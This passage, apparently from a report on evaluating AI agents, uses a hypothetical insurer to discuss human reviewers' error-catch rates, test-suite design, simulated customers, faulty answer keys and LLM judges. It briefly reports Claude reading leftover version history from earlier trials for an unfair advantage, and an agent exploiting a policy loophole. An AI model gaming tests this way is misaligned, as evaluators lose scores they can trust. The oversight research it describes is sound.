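Anthropic's counts also give a rough estimate of how much human and automated misses overlap. The automated check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of those, or about 5%. If the misses had been unrelated, the testers would have refused about 16. Adding human review to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. For approvals of this kind, a tired human adds very little to a good automated check.

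Outside the experiment, Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm, so this comparison is less informative than the experiment.

### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 study in which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images for a target. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

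Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped known breast cancers into the ordinary work of a clinic, where cancers are rare, and also tested specialists on the same cases in a set where cancers were common. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the specialists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the other set. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an even larger difference in a luggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare items in the game were different objects from the common ones, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

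Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many misses to haste: people get used to answering "nothing there" and answer too fast, but can often correct themselves if they get the chance. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and concluded that inattention is the main cause. If haste is to blame, the insurer could hold each approved reply for a minute so that staff can recall it, but this would do little to help a reviewer who wasn't paying attention.

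These studies all involved searching images, and it isn't clear how far their results apply to reading. A tumour is somewhere in the image being searched, but a reviewer has to check another document to find the evidence that a deductible is wrong. If the effect does carry over, reviewers will probably open that document less often. Biro and colleagues similarly suggest that their physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound, but they didn't test this.

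A direct test would give reviewers the same faulty AI drafts among different numbers of good ones. None of the experiments on AI output described so far did this. They used very different error rates, though, and most were far above the insurer's 1%:

| Experiment | Reviewers | How common the errors were | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues, no warning | 207 people online | 12 of 18 answers | 25% of minor errors, 48% of major ones |
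| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 suggestions | 20–46%, depending on experience |
| Dong and colleagues | 12 experts | 34 of 120 scores, 26 of them analysed | 44% |
| Biro and colleagues | 20 physicians | 4 of 18 drafts | about 33% |
| Song and colleagues, invented content only | 6 physicians | 1 of 50 drafts | 5 of 6 physicians |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | one command per session | 13.6% |

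The two experiments in the table with the rarest errors have the highest and the lowest catch rates. The tasks differ too much for the table to show a simple relation between rarity and misses. But if the low-prevalence effect applies to text at all, most of these experiments overstate the share of errors reviewers would catch at an insurer where 99 replies in 100 are fine, so a 30% catch rate may be optimistic.

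### The cost of looking things up

Comparing a reply with its source takes time. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes. Only 25% mentioned comparing it with another source, but the question was open-ended, so others may have done this without mentioning it. Some who didn't check said checking would defeat the purpose of using AI, which was to be quick.

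Another 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they already knew. This is a sensible way to save time and it catches obvious errors, but it misses subtle ones because they give no reason to check.

Reviewers also have less reason to check a draft carefully when checking takes up the time the draft saves. The physicians in Song's study took a median of 69.5 seconds to write a discharge note by hand and 32 seconds to edit the model's draft, a saving of about 37 seconds that one extra look at the patient's record could use up. In simulations of AI systems that turn a consultation into a medical note, clinicians took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026, *For the record*).

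At 32 seconds a reply, the insurer's staff could review all 10,000 monthly replies in about 89 hours. At 4.5 minutes a reply, they would need 750 hours, or roughly five full-time employees. With a 30% catch rate, the slower review would take 25 hours for each error caught. Slower reviewers should catch more than 30%, but even if they caught every error, each would take seven and a half hours. That time is worth spending to catch a wrong refund of $5,000, but not a slightly wrong one of $80.

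The effort of checking also depends on the kind of statement. Sánchez suggests that AI helps radiologists more than it helps with open-ended diagnosis partly because a radiologist can check a flagged spot by looking at it, while checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This remains a hypothesis, but the insurer's agent makes both easy-to-check and hard-to-check statements. A reviewer can compare a stated deductible with the policy in seconds. To check "You are covered for water damage", the reviewer has to read the exclusions and work out which apply to this customer, which is most of the work of answering the question without the agent.

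Some people respond to this burden by turning off action approval. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have used a mode that skips permission requests or have turned off requests for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips requests. An organisation that relies on action approval should check whether its staff still have it on.

### When reviewers do catch errors

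Claude Code users evidently do read some of what they are asked to approve. They refuse only 3% of requests to run a single command but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Plans come up less often, and users can compare them with what they wanted. Neither percentage measures the share of errors that users catch, since most single commands are harmless and users may reject a sound plan because they would prefer another. The figures support asking people fewer and larger questions, but they don't show that people find the errors in plans.

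*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in one New York health system used only 19.4% of the replies that AI drafted for them. They were clearly not accepting every draft, but a professional can ignore a draft because it is useless or because no reply is necessary, without having spotted an error in it.

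Song and colleagues audited their 50 drafts and found one that recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. This was the model's own error rather than a planted one. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. The result is encouraging, but it covers a single error, and the physicians had an advantage that most reviewers lack. They had already written up the same patient by hand, so they had worked out what happened before they saw the draft.

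An older result needs more care. O´Kane and colleagues write that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Read quickly, this looks like a catch rate of nearly 90% for physicians checking AI. The numbers come from Zhou and colleagues, who examined 217 notes from 2016, and they are the shares of notes with at least one such error. There were also two rounds of review:

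| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After a professional transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

Transcriptionists cut the number of significant errors by 91%, and the physicians then cut the remainder by about half. The software made many errors that no language model would make now, such as turning "serial" into "cereal" in the name of a procedure. So the drop to 7.8% is weak evidence of how well physicians correct fluent drafts.

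It is still evidence about transcriptionists, whose whole job is to correct the text, normally while listening to the recording. Reviewers with the source and time to check the text against it can evidently catch most errors, at least when many of the errors look odd. They still won't catch all of them. Zhou and colleagues had two trained people mark every error in a sample of notes, and each missed about 22% of the errors the other found.

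### Changes that raise the catch rate

The easiest change is to add a warning. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, a line saying that answers might contain inaccurate information raised the share of minor hallucinations that people spotted from 25% to 32%, and of major ones from 48% to 57%, without reducing their trust in the true answers. At the insurer, a seven-point gain would mean catching seven more errors a month. That would justify adding one line of text, but the experiment lasted about 15 minutes, and staff who see the same line 330 times a day will probably stop reading it. Respondents in Kelley and colleagues' survey disliked general reminders that AI makes mistakes and preferred instructions to check the result.

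Putting the source beside the draft reduces the effort of looking things up. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed 560 people true and false AI answers. One group saw only the answers, another also saw three search results for each, and a third had to run a search themselves. Both groups with search results believed the false answers less than the first group did. Those who searched for themselves also believed the true answers more, which should mean fewer false alarms. However, they had to upload a screenshot of their search, and busy employees might not search when it's optional.

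The insurer could show the relevant part of the customer's policy next to each reply. But if the software shows only the section that the agent cited, the reviewer can see that section 7.2 is about something else, but won't see the exclusion that the agent left out. For questions about coverage, the software should always show the exclusions too.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers write down a judgement before seeing the draft, but the evidence for this is thin. Dong's experts scored every video before they saw the AI's scores, but still let more than half of the planted errors pass. They rarely changed their own scores, though, so many may have kept a correct judgement while failing to object to the AI's wrong one. Song's physicians also wrote their own notes first, and did well. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the AI's work first. Writing an answer first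 also takes about as much work as answering without an agent, so the insurer could do this only for a small share of replies.

Planting known errors has better support, mostly from studies of people searching images. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in only 10% of the 250 ordinary displays. When the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T, and told the students afterwards where it was, they found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays and false alarms stayed rare. Airports already do something similar. Their software inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and immediately tells a screener who spots one that it was a test.

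In further experiments by the same group, students had to look for both Ts and Os, and the benefit went mainly to whichever letter the researchers planted more often. The planted displays seemed to work by making the target appear more common, rather than through the feedback alone. An insurer that plants only wrong deductibles may therefore train its staff to find only wrong deductibles. Becker and colleagues added one planted display for every five ordinary ones. At that rate, the insurer would need 2,000 planted errors a month, and its software would have to stop all of them from reaching customers.

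Earlier results are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a series of attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets, including slowing them down and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases didn't improve detection beyond what a second reader achieves. Becker and colleagues cite conflicting results on second readers. If the two readers' misses were unrelated, a second reader would at best reduce the insurer's 70 escaped errors to 49. The misses are probably related, because an omission that one person overlooks is likely to be overlooked by the next.

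Some evidence also supports having staff handle part of the work without the agent. Sánchez reviews a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who began using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the share of patients in whom they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% in the three months before the change to 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. But the fall was quick, and it fits Mitchell and colleagues' worry about fading skill.

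Nobody has yet tried all of these changes together on people who review an agent's work. An insurer could learn more about its own reviewers by planting a modest number of errors than from any of the experiments above, because it would be measuring its own staff on the kind of reply they review. If staff caught 12 of 40 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be 30%, give or take about 14 points. With 200 planted errors, the margin would shrink to about 6 points. The errors should be copies of ones the agent has made, including omissions, since invented errors may be easier to spot.

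## How a large set of test cases is built

An insurer that plants copies of its agent's errors among its staff's drafts already has the start of a test suite. For each error, it has a record of the situation and the right answer, which it can use to test the agent's next version.

### From a complaint to a test case

Anthropic's guide recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. The insurer would look through complaints, corrected replies and reversed refunds, and add the checks its engineers already run by hand before a release. It would put the most harmful failures first. If no agent is in use yet, the insurer can run a prototype on old requests and collect its mistakes.

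Someone then has to write up each failure so that the right result is clear. The guide's standard is that two experts, working separately, would agree on whether a trial passed. "Tells the customer that the policy excludes leaks lasting more than 14 days" probably meets that standard, but "Handles the question about water damage well" does not. The instructions must also match what the grader checks. The evaluation group METR found that in some of its own tasks, the instructions gave a score to reach but the grader passed only agents that exceeded it, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them.

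Each case also needs a reference solution, a worked answer that passes every grader. For a refund case, an engineer would make the refund by hand in the practice database and run the grader on the result. If the grader rejects it, the test is broken. The engineer can also enter a wrong refund to confirm that the grader rejects it. When a strong model never passes a task over many trials, Anthropic first suspects a fault in the task rather than in the model.

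Some cases should require the agent to refuse or do nothing. If a refund is the correct outcome in every refund case, an agent that refunds everyone gets a perfect score. Anthropic had this problem when it tested web search in its chatbot. If the cases had only checked whether the model searched when it needed to, a model that searched for almost everything would have scored well, so the team added questions that the model could answer from memory.

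Every trial has to start from a fresh copy of the records. Otherwise a refund from the first trial will still be there in the second, and an agent that correctly declines to pay again will fail. Leftover files can also give an agent an unfair advantage, as happened in some of Anthropic's internal tests when Claude read the version history from earlier trials.

Engineers will change the agent until it passes the cases they can see, so they need a held-out set, which they don't look at while making changes. The insurer might work with 300 cases and hold out another 100. It should split them by underlying situation, because if versions of the same complaint end up on both sides, the held-out set no longer tests anything new. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a study of automated checks on AI-written medical notes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tuned their prompts on 65 consultations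 and reserved another 47 before the tuning began. But ten of the 47 had already appeared in an exploratory run, so the final test of one part of their method was only partly independent. Once engineers have studied a held-out failure, they should move that case to the working set and replace it with a new one.

Test cases also go out of date. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page on τ-bench, a widely used set of simulated airline and shopping requests, mentions tasks with past dates that make the requested action impossible. The insurer can keep the date fixed in its practice database. It can also record which policy version each answer depends on, so that it can flag every affected case when a deductible changes.

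### Fifty cases or thousands

Anthropic's documentation for developers seems to contradict its guide. In the documentation, Anthropic recommends putting volume ahead of quality, with many questions and slightly less accurate automated grading rather than a few questions that people grade by hand.

The two pieces of advice suit different stages. Early in development, one change to the agent can have a large effect, and 50 cases are enough to detect it. A team can also read all 50 transcripts, which is how it learns whether its graders work. But an agent that errs on 1% of typical requests has about a 60% chance of passing all 50 typical cases, so a set this small can't justify deploying it.

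Adding cases only helps with mistakes that average out. With a thousand cases, the insurer can compare two versions fairly even if an automated grader fails some good replies at random. But more cases won't correct an answer key that has the wrong deductible for every renewed policy. So it is reasonable to prefer volume once people have checked the graders and a sample of the answers. Questions about exclusions are hard to grade, so for these the insurer may learn more from 100 cases its experts have checked than from 1,000 that nobody has read.

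### Where the other cases come from

Production records are probably the best source, because real customers wrote the requests. Five of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had built their own benchmarks. One team had experts label cases from scratch, and the other four drew on existing tests, logs and support tickets. Teams in several fields started with a small set of trusted questions and answers, then added users' interactions and had experts review them.

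A test set built only from complaints would be skewed, because customers complain about errors they notice and usually miss subtle hallucinations. The insurer should also draw requests at random and have an expert work out the right answer to each.

Engineers can then vary each case. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) describe the task separately from the customer, and run the same task with an expert and a non-expert customer. Any consistent difference in the results comes from the customer, not the task. The insurer could also vary the records and the wording. Fifty original cases, two kinds of customer, five sets of records and four phrasings make 2,000 tests. These tests still cover only 50 situations, and an agent that misunderstands one may fail all 40 tests based on it.

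Language models can also invent whole cases, as Anthropic's documentation suggests. *ATBench* (2026) contains 1,000 synthetic records of agents acting safely or unsafely. After automatic filtering, five graduate students who research agent safety checked all of them. They changed the "safe" or "unsafe" label on only five records. However, they made 165 corrections to more detailed labels, such as the cause of the failure, and these affected 129 of the roughly 500 unsafe records. Synthetic cases may therefore be accurate enough to calculate a pass rate even when their detailed labels are not accurate enough to show engineers what to repair.

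Invented cases also tend to be tidier than real ones. Fox and colleagues used a model to extract the important facts from each consultation. In their first attempt, they discarded 10% of the results from consultations they had written themselves, but 33% of the results from real recordings, which contained garbled speech and small talk. They reduced the second figure to 7% only after rewriting the instructions, removing a misleading header and deleting some disputed items.

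Coding assistants can write the software that runs and grades the tests, though they need supervision. Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, had assistants write evaluations for 20 agents. Without specialised guidance, 17.5% of the evaluations ran and gave meaningful results the first time, compared with 65% when the assistants had instructions and templates. Newer models probably do better. Some faulty evaluations treated the agent's own output as the correct answer, which is easy to overlook because the agent then passes every trial. Running the suite on a deliberately broken agent would expose this fault.

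### Simulated customers

A fixed script of customer messages stops making sense as soon as the agent replies unexpectedly. Most large sets of test conversations therefore use a second language model to play the customer. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but simulated customers are often easier to serve than real ones.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators that faced the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the best-performing ones. People often left out details, whereas simulators tended to volunteer names and order numbers at the start. People also wrote more short messages, which made up 29% of their messages but 1% of those from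 GPT-4o, one of the simulators. The people were paid to play a role, so actual customers, with their own money at stake, may differ even more from simulators.

An error of up to 14 points would make the insurer's 98% threshold almost meaningless. Changing the simulator alone can also change the score. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), an older agent's success rate on shopping tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, depending on which model played the customer.

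Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulation can make tasks look too hard. On tasks where the agent had failed every simulated run, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. Part of that gap comes from selecting tasks with a success rate of zero, which can only go up. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, the agent succeeded with 39.0% of participants, so simulation had made those tasks look too easy. The agent also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), and the simulated results were less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English. An insurer that tests only with simulated customers could miss a difference like this.

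Simulated users also react differently from people to false statements, which is more worrying for subtle hallucinations. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared users' replies in real chatbot conversations with simulated replies, after the assistant had agreed or disagreed with something the user believed. People pushed back more when the assistant disagreed with them (20.5%) than when it agreed (8.2%), while the main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both situations. Luna's reaction depended much more than people's on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant disagreed with the user, Luna objected to 21% of the positions that another model judged correct and 49% of those judged incorrect, compared with 19% and 24% for people.

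At the insurer, a simulated customer like this might challenge a wrong deductible that a real customer would believe, which gives the agent a chance to correct itself and pass. Telling Luna to use only what the user had shown reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The newer simulators Huang tried, including Claude Opus 5.5, responded to disagreement more like people do, but they also objected more often when the assistant was wrong. The insurer can look for this by checking transcripts to see whether the agent got the fact right before the customer objected.

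Simulated customers are also too patient. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated replies with real ones in 2,790 sales conversations at a Chinese matchmaking service. Real customers who didn't buy showed resistance in 25.1% of the sampled replies, but the simulated versions of them did so in only 13.5%. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest mostly moved the error to simulations of customers who did buy. An insurance agent that asks ten needless questions may therefore pass tests with simulated customers, even though real customers might give up on it.

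Simulated users are hard to check for faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced ten kinds of fault into simulated users, such as changing the user's goal or approving broken work. Methods from four earlier studies each detected at most six, and some of their combined scores rose when the simulator approved broken work. The team's own new method detected all ten, but the team had also designed the faults.

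Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that includes every kind, both easy and hard. If the agent does much worse with people than with simulators, the insurer should doubt the simulated score, however many cases it is based on.

### Testing for subtle hallucinations

Most requests give the agent little opportunity to make a subtle error, so engineers have to create such opportunities. One way is to plant a near-miss, a wrong fact that closely resembles the right one. For example, the customer's folder might hold last year's policy beside the current one. To find suitable near-misses, Fox and colleagues listed, for each consultation, wrong statements that a medical note could plausibly contain, together with what the transcript established.

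Another way is to ask for something the sources lack. In a companion study, Fox and colleagues audited three commercial note-writing products, and two of them recorded a physical examination for a telephone consultation, which can't include one. The insurer could ask for a refund's arrival date when its records don't contain one.

Engineers have to confirm that the fact is missing. Fox and colleagues made 126 attempts to remove a fact completely from a medical note, and only 71 passed their checks. In many of the others, the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. If an engineer deletes an exclusion from section 9 of a policy, it may still appear in the summary on the first page, and an agent that finds it there isn't hallucinating.

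A test can also require the agent to trace each claim to a passage or record. A program checks that the passage exists, and another grader checks that it supports the claim. Without the second check, a reference to the wrong section could pass, as it could with Maiorano's citation measure. Tracing doesn't reveal omissions, because if a reply leaves out an exclusion, there is no claim to trace. The case should therefore list the facts a correct reply must contain, especially since Fox and colleagues found that LLM judges performed close to chance at spotting omissions without such a list.

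These three cases use all of these methods. In each one, the date in the practice database is June 10.

| | Old deductible | Slow leak | Second refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it tests | A near-miss in the records | An exclusion that the reply must include and trace | A payment to refuse, and a date that the records lack |
| Starting records | A phone policy renewed on March 1 with a $250 deductible; last year's policy, with a $500 deductible, in the same folder | A home policy; section 6 covers sudden escapes of water, and section 9 excludes leaks that began more than 14 days before the customer reported them | Two $80 payments for March; one $80 refund issued on June 5 and marked "processing", with no arrival date |
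| Customer's request | "I cracked my screen on Monday. What would I pay if I claimed?" | "There's water damage under my sink. Am I covered?" | "You charged me twice in March. Refund me, and tell me what day I'll get it." |
| Given only if the agent asks or raises it | Nothing more | The leak began two months ago | Details that confirm the customer's identity |
| Conditions for passing | Gives $250, traces it to the current policy and changes no records | Establishes when the leak began, then explains that section 9 excludes it; cites sections 6 and 9; offers a review by a person | Confirms identity; makes no new payment; says that an $80 refund went out on June 5; says that the records give no arrival date |
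| Conditions for failing | Gives $500 as the current figure, cites last year's policy or opens a claim | Says at any point that this damage is covered, or leaves out the 14-day limit | Pays again, denies the double charge or gives an arrival date |
| Reference solution | "Your deductible is $250, under the policy that began on March 1." | Asks when the leak began, then replies: "Section 6 covers sudden leaks, but section 9 excludes this one because it began more than 14 days ago. I can ask a colleague to review that." | After the identity check: "We refunded $80 on June 5. It is still processing, and I don't have an arrival date." |
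| Grader | Code checks the amount, the source and the records | Code checks that the cited sections exist; a claims expert or a tested LLM judge reads the replies | Code counts the refunds; a tested LLM judge checks the message for a date |

"Second refund" belongs beside the earlier test in which a customer who paid twice should get one payment back. The complaints are almost the same but the right actions are opposite, so an agent can't pass both tests by responding the same way each time. "Slow leak" is only difficult if the simulated customer doesn't mention the leak's history unprompted, and many simulators would mention it. Two claims handlers should also work through the case separately before it is added to the suite. If one of them thinks the 14 days start when the customer notices the leak, the policy wording or the case needs fixing.

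### When the answer key is wrong

Expert work, such as the insurer's old staff replies, can be a poor answer key. Fox and colleagues had a model compare 98 clinician-written reference notes, from two public collections, with transcripts of the same consultations. All 98 notes had differences that could affect the patient's care or someone's understanding of the case, averaging 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts were the most common kind. Some notes also turned a guess into a diagnosis, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite finding.

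These numbers show that the notes are a poor answer key for completeness, because an AI system could lose marks for including something the clinician left out. They don't show that the clinicians wrote bad notes, since the auditor was a single model applying a strict standard, and the notes with the higher average were meant to be brief. The auditing method seems fairly reliable at finding facts. On consultations the researchers wrote themselves, it recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had listed as necessary.

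Fox and colleagues instead built their key from the transcripts. A model listed the facts a correct note needed, each with a short supporting quotation. Each list then went through three checks, one for unsupported facts, one for trivial or missing facts, and one for information that couldn't have come from the transcript. The model could revise a list with serious problems once, and the researchers usually discarded the list if the problems remained. They then used the remaining lists to correct the clinicians' notes, but 17 of the 98 corrected notes still failed the strictest check.

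The model also listed many more necessary facts per consultation than the researchers did (42 versus 24), so a model-written answer key may require too many facts. Fox and colleagues had to separate the core facts from the rest.

The insurer could follow the same order, deriving answers from the policy, the customer's file and the payment log, and using old replies mainly as a source of questions. The audit is also a problem for supporters of human review, because it suggests that even text an expert has approved must be checked before it is treated as correct.

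Published benchmarks have faulty answer keys too. In the original τ-bench, 24 of the 50 airline tasks had known faults, according to Princeton HAL. Some keys required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy didn't allow it to cancel. The maintainers have since issued a newer version. Fault rates vary widely between benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports major faults in 77 of 225 tasks in one coding benchmark and 7 of 50 in a finance benchmark, but in none of the 114 telecom tasks in τ-bench's successor. An automated audit will make some mistakes, but a difference this large probably reflects how carefully people built the tasks.

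Even a few errors in the answer key matter when the threshold is high. If 8 of the insurer's 400 answers are wrong, an agent that gets every case right scores 98% and only just passes, while one that makes the same eight mistakes as the key scores 100%. Engineers who investigate only failed trials would miss the errors that the agent shares with the key, so they should also read a sample of the passes.

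Rerunning the software that produced the answer key won't find them either. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces errors shared by the program that generates the reference answers and the program that later checks them. If the insurer's engineers misread the 14-day rule and write their misreading into both programs, both will give the same wrong answers. Someone who didn't write the programs should work out a sample of answers from the policy itself.

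### How much of real use a suite covers

Mitchell and colleagues object that nobody can list every situation an agent will meet. That is true, but an organisation can still find out roughly how much of its work the list covers. The insurer could begin by sorting its 10,000 monthly requests by type, and then decide how many of its 400 cases each type needs:

| Type of request | Requests a month | Harm from a bad error | Test cases |
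|---|---|---|---|
| Bills, dates and documents | 5,500 | Low | 60 |
| Questions about coverage | 2,500 | High | 140 |
| Refunds up to $500 | 1,500 | Medium | 60 |
| Cancellations and changes | 380 | High | 50 |
| Refunds above $500 | 100 | High | 50 |
| Suspected fraud, threats and requests about someone else's policy | 20 | Very high | 40 |

If the suite had the same mix of cases as the traffic, it would contain four large refunds, and an agent that failed all of them could still score 99%. The table includes 50 instead, so the plain average no longer estimates performance in use. Suppose the agent passes 80% of the large-refund cases and 99% of everything else. Its plain average is 96.6%, but its score weighted by how often each type occurs is 98.8%. That meets the insurer's threshold, even though the agent would mishandle about 20 large refunds a month. The insurer therefore needs to see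 the score for each type as well as the weighted total.

*SABER* (2025) offers some support for including more test cases for actions that change records. In its analysis of τ-bench runs, each additional departure from the correct record-changing actions cut the odds of success by 55–92% on airline tasks and 87–96% on shopping tasks. But success on τ-bench depends largely on the final records, so wrong changes were bound to matter most. A better reason to test these actions heavily is that their errors, such as a wrong payment, are harder to undo than errors in what the agent writes.

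The column for harm needs written definitions. Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same medical details without any definitions, and their agreement was barely better than chance (0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Two other models reached 0.66 with a written rubric, but most of the items were also different, so the rubric may not explain the whole improvement. Models using the rubric had to answer first whether someone would act differently because of the error, and then whether the error removed a safeguard. An insurer could ask the same two questions about a wrong reply.

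Staff could estimate what the table leaves out by taking 300 recent requests at random and trying to place each one in a row. If six fit nowhere, about 200 requests a month are of an unlisted kind. If all 300 fit, the true share of unlisted kinds could still be as high as 1%, or 100 a month. A request can also fit a row without resembling any case in it. For example, a question about a burst pipe in a rented flat with a lapsed policy counts as a question about coverage, but the suite may have no case that combines those facts.

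An incomplete list matters more when many requests fall outside it, when those requests can do a lot of harm, and when the agent fails to recognise them and pass them to a person. Engineers can test for that failure by including some requests that fit no row in the list.

Coverage also changes after release. A storm could double the number of questions about water damage in a week, and a new product could bring questions that no test case covers. Repeating the sample of 300 each month would reveal some of these changes, though usually only after the agent has answered some of the new requests. At least seven of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed still had incomplete coverage and relied on expert review while they built their test sets.

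## Whether automated graders can be trusted

Even a suite with good coverage and a correct answer key can produce a wrong score, because a grader has to compare each trial with the key. Anthropic recommends code wherever it can do the job, LLM judges where it can't, and people mainly to validate the results. At the insurer, the automated graders would differ like this:

| Grader | What it examines | A bad result it can pass | A good result it can fail |
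|---|---|---|---|
| Code that checks text or tool calls | Words, numbers, citations, steps taken | "Your deductible was $250 but is now $500" | "Two hundred and fifty dollars", when the code looks for "$250" |
| Code that checks the final records | Refunds, addresses and files after the trial | A correct refund with a false statement about coverage | A correct refund with a status the engineers didn't expect |
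| LLM judge | The reply and whatever records the engineers supply | A reply that leaves out an exclusion | A correct reply whose evidence is hard to match to the customer |

An agent can't pass a check of the final records just by claiming success in its closing message. But the check covers only the records that the engineers chose to compare. A check limited to refunds would pass an agent that pays the right refund but also overwrites the customer's address, so the check should compare the whole practice database with the expected one. Even then, it can't show whether the agent answered correctly when no records should change. In the "Slow leak" case, an agent that wrongly promises cover leaves the database in the same state as one that explains the exclusion.

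Graders written in code can also fail good work. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. One grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks had random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. After researchers fixed these faults and gave the model less restrictive agent software, it scored 95%. Fixing the grader accounts for only part of that rise, but a team that trusted the first score would have rejected a capable agent.

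Anthropic advises against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid approaches that nobody anticipated. This is generally good advice, but the insurer needs exceptions, because an agent that pays a refund and then confirms the customer's identity has acted wrongly even if the final records are correct.

Sometimes it isn't clear whether the agent or the test is wrong. Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task after finding a loophole in the airline's policy, though Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer. An insurer might not want its agent to find loopholes in its refund policy, so someone there would have to decide whether such a trial passes.

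### LLM judges and missing facts

Code can't reliably tell whether a reply about water damage explains the exclusion properly, so the insurer would need an LLM judge or a person to check. Fox and colleagues tested how well LLM judges find errors. They took medical notes that contained every fact on their checked lists and made 500 copies, each with one error. They removed a fact in 298 copies and added or altered one in the other 202.

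They then tried eight judge designs, covering every combination of three choices. The judge checked either accuracy alone or both accuracy and completeness, gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and ran once or eight times.

The first measure compared each flawed note with its correct version. A judge earned one point for rating the flawed note lower and half a point for a tie, so guessing would give an average of 0.5. The eight judge designs averaged 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when the error was a missing fact.

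The judges did worse when they had no correct version to compare with, as is the case in ordinary use. The two yes-or-no designs that asked about completeness flagged 40–42% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of the complete ones. The designs that gave scores raised fewer false alarms, but none caught more than 8.3% of the omissions.

Running the judge eight times helped only slightly, and the gains from automatic prompt-rewriting software disappeared on held-out consultations. But when Fox and colleagues explicitly told a judge to report omissions, it caught 26% of them, up from 13%, while its false alarm rate stayed at 12%. The rates depend on the model, since a judge from a second model family caught about 20% of omissions with a false alarm rate below 4%. That judge was still much better at finding added content than missing facts.

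The difference is probably because an omission leaves the judge no text to check. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Fu and colleagues, in which models had trouble finding deletions even when they had both the original and the edited document. The models did much better when the researchers put markers where text had been removed. A judge in ordinary use can't have such markers, because nobody knows where the gaps are.

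Human reviewers may not share this weakness. The physicians in Biro's experiment missed most errors of every kind, but they caught omissions about as often as false statements. If that holds elsewhere, a human reviewer could catch some of the omissions that an LLM judge misses.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

Fox and colleagues got better results by replacing "Is anything missing?" with a series of specific questions. In their first method, a model lists the important facts from the transcript, about 39 per consultation, and grades them by importance, which is much how they had built their answer key. A model then checks the note for each fact. A question such as "Does the note record the allergy to clindamycin?" gives it something definite to look for.

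The list alone produced about a third of the improvement. On the held-out consultations, an ordinary judge averaged 0.57 on missing facts. It averaged 0.63 when the list was added to its prompt but it still gave a single overall score. A simpler version of the new method, which gives a separate answer for each fact, averaged 0.79.

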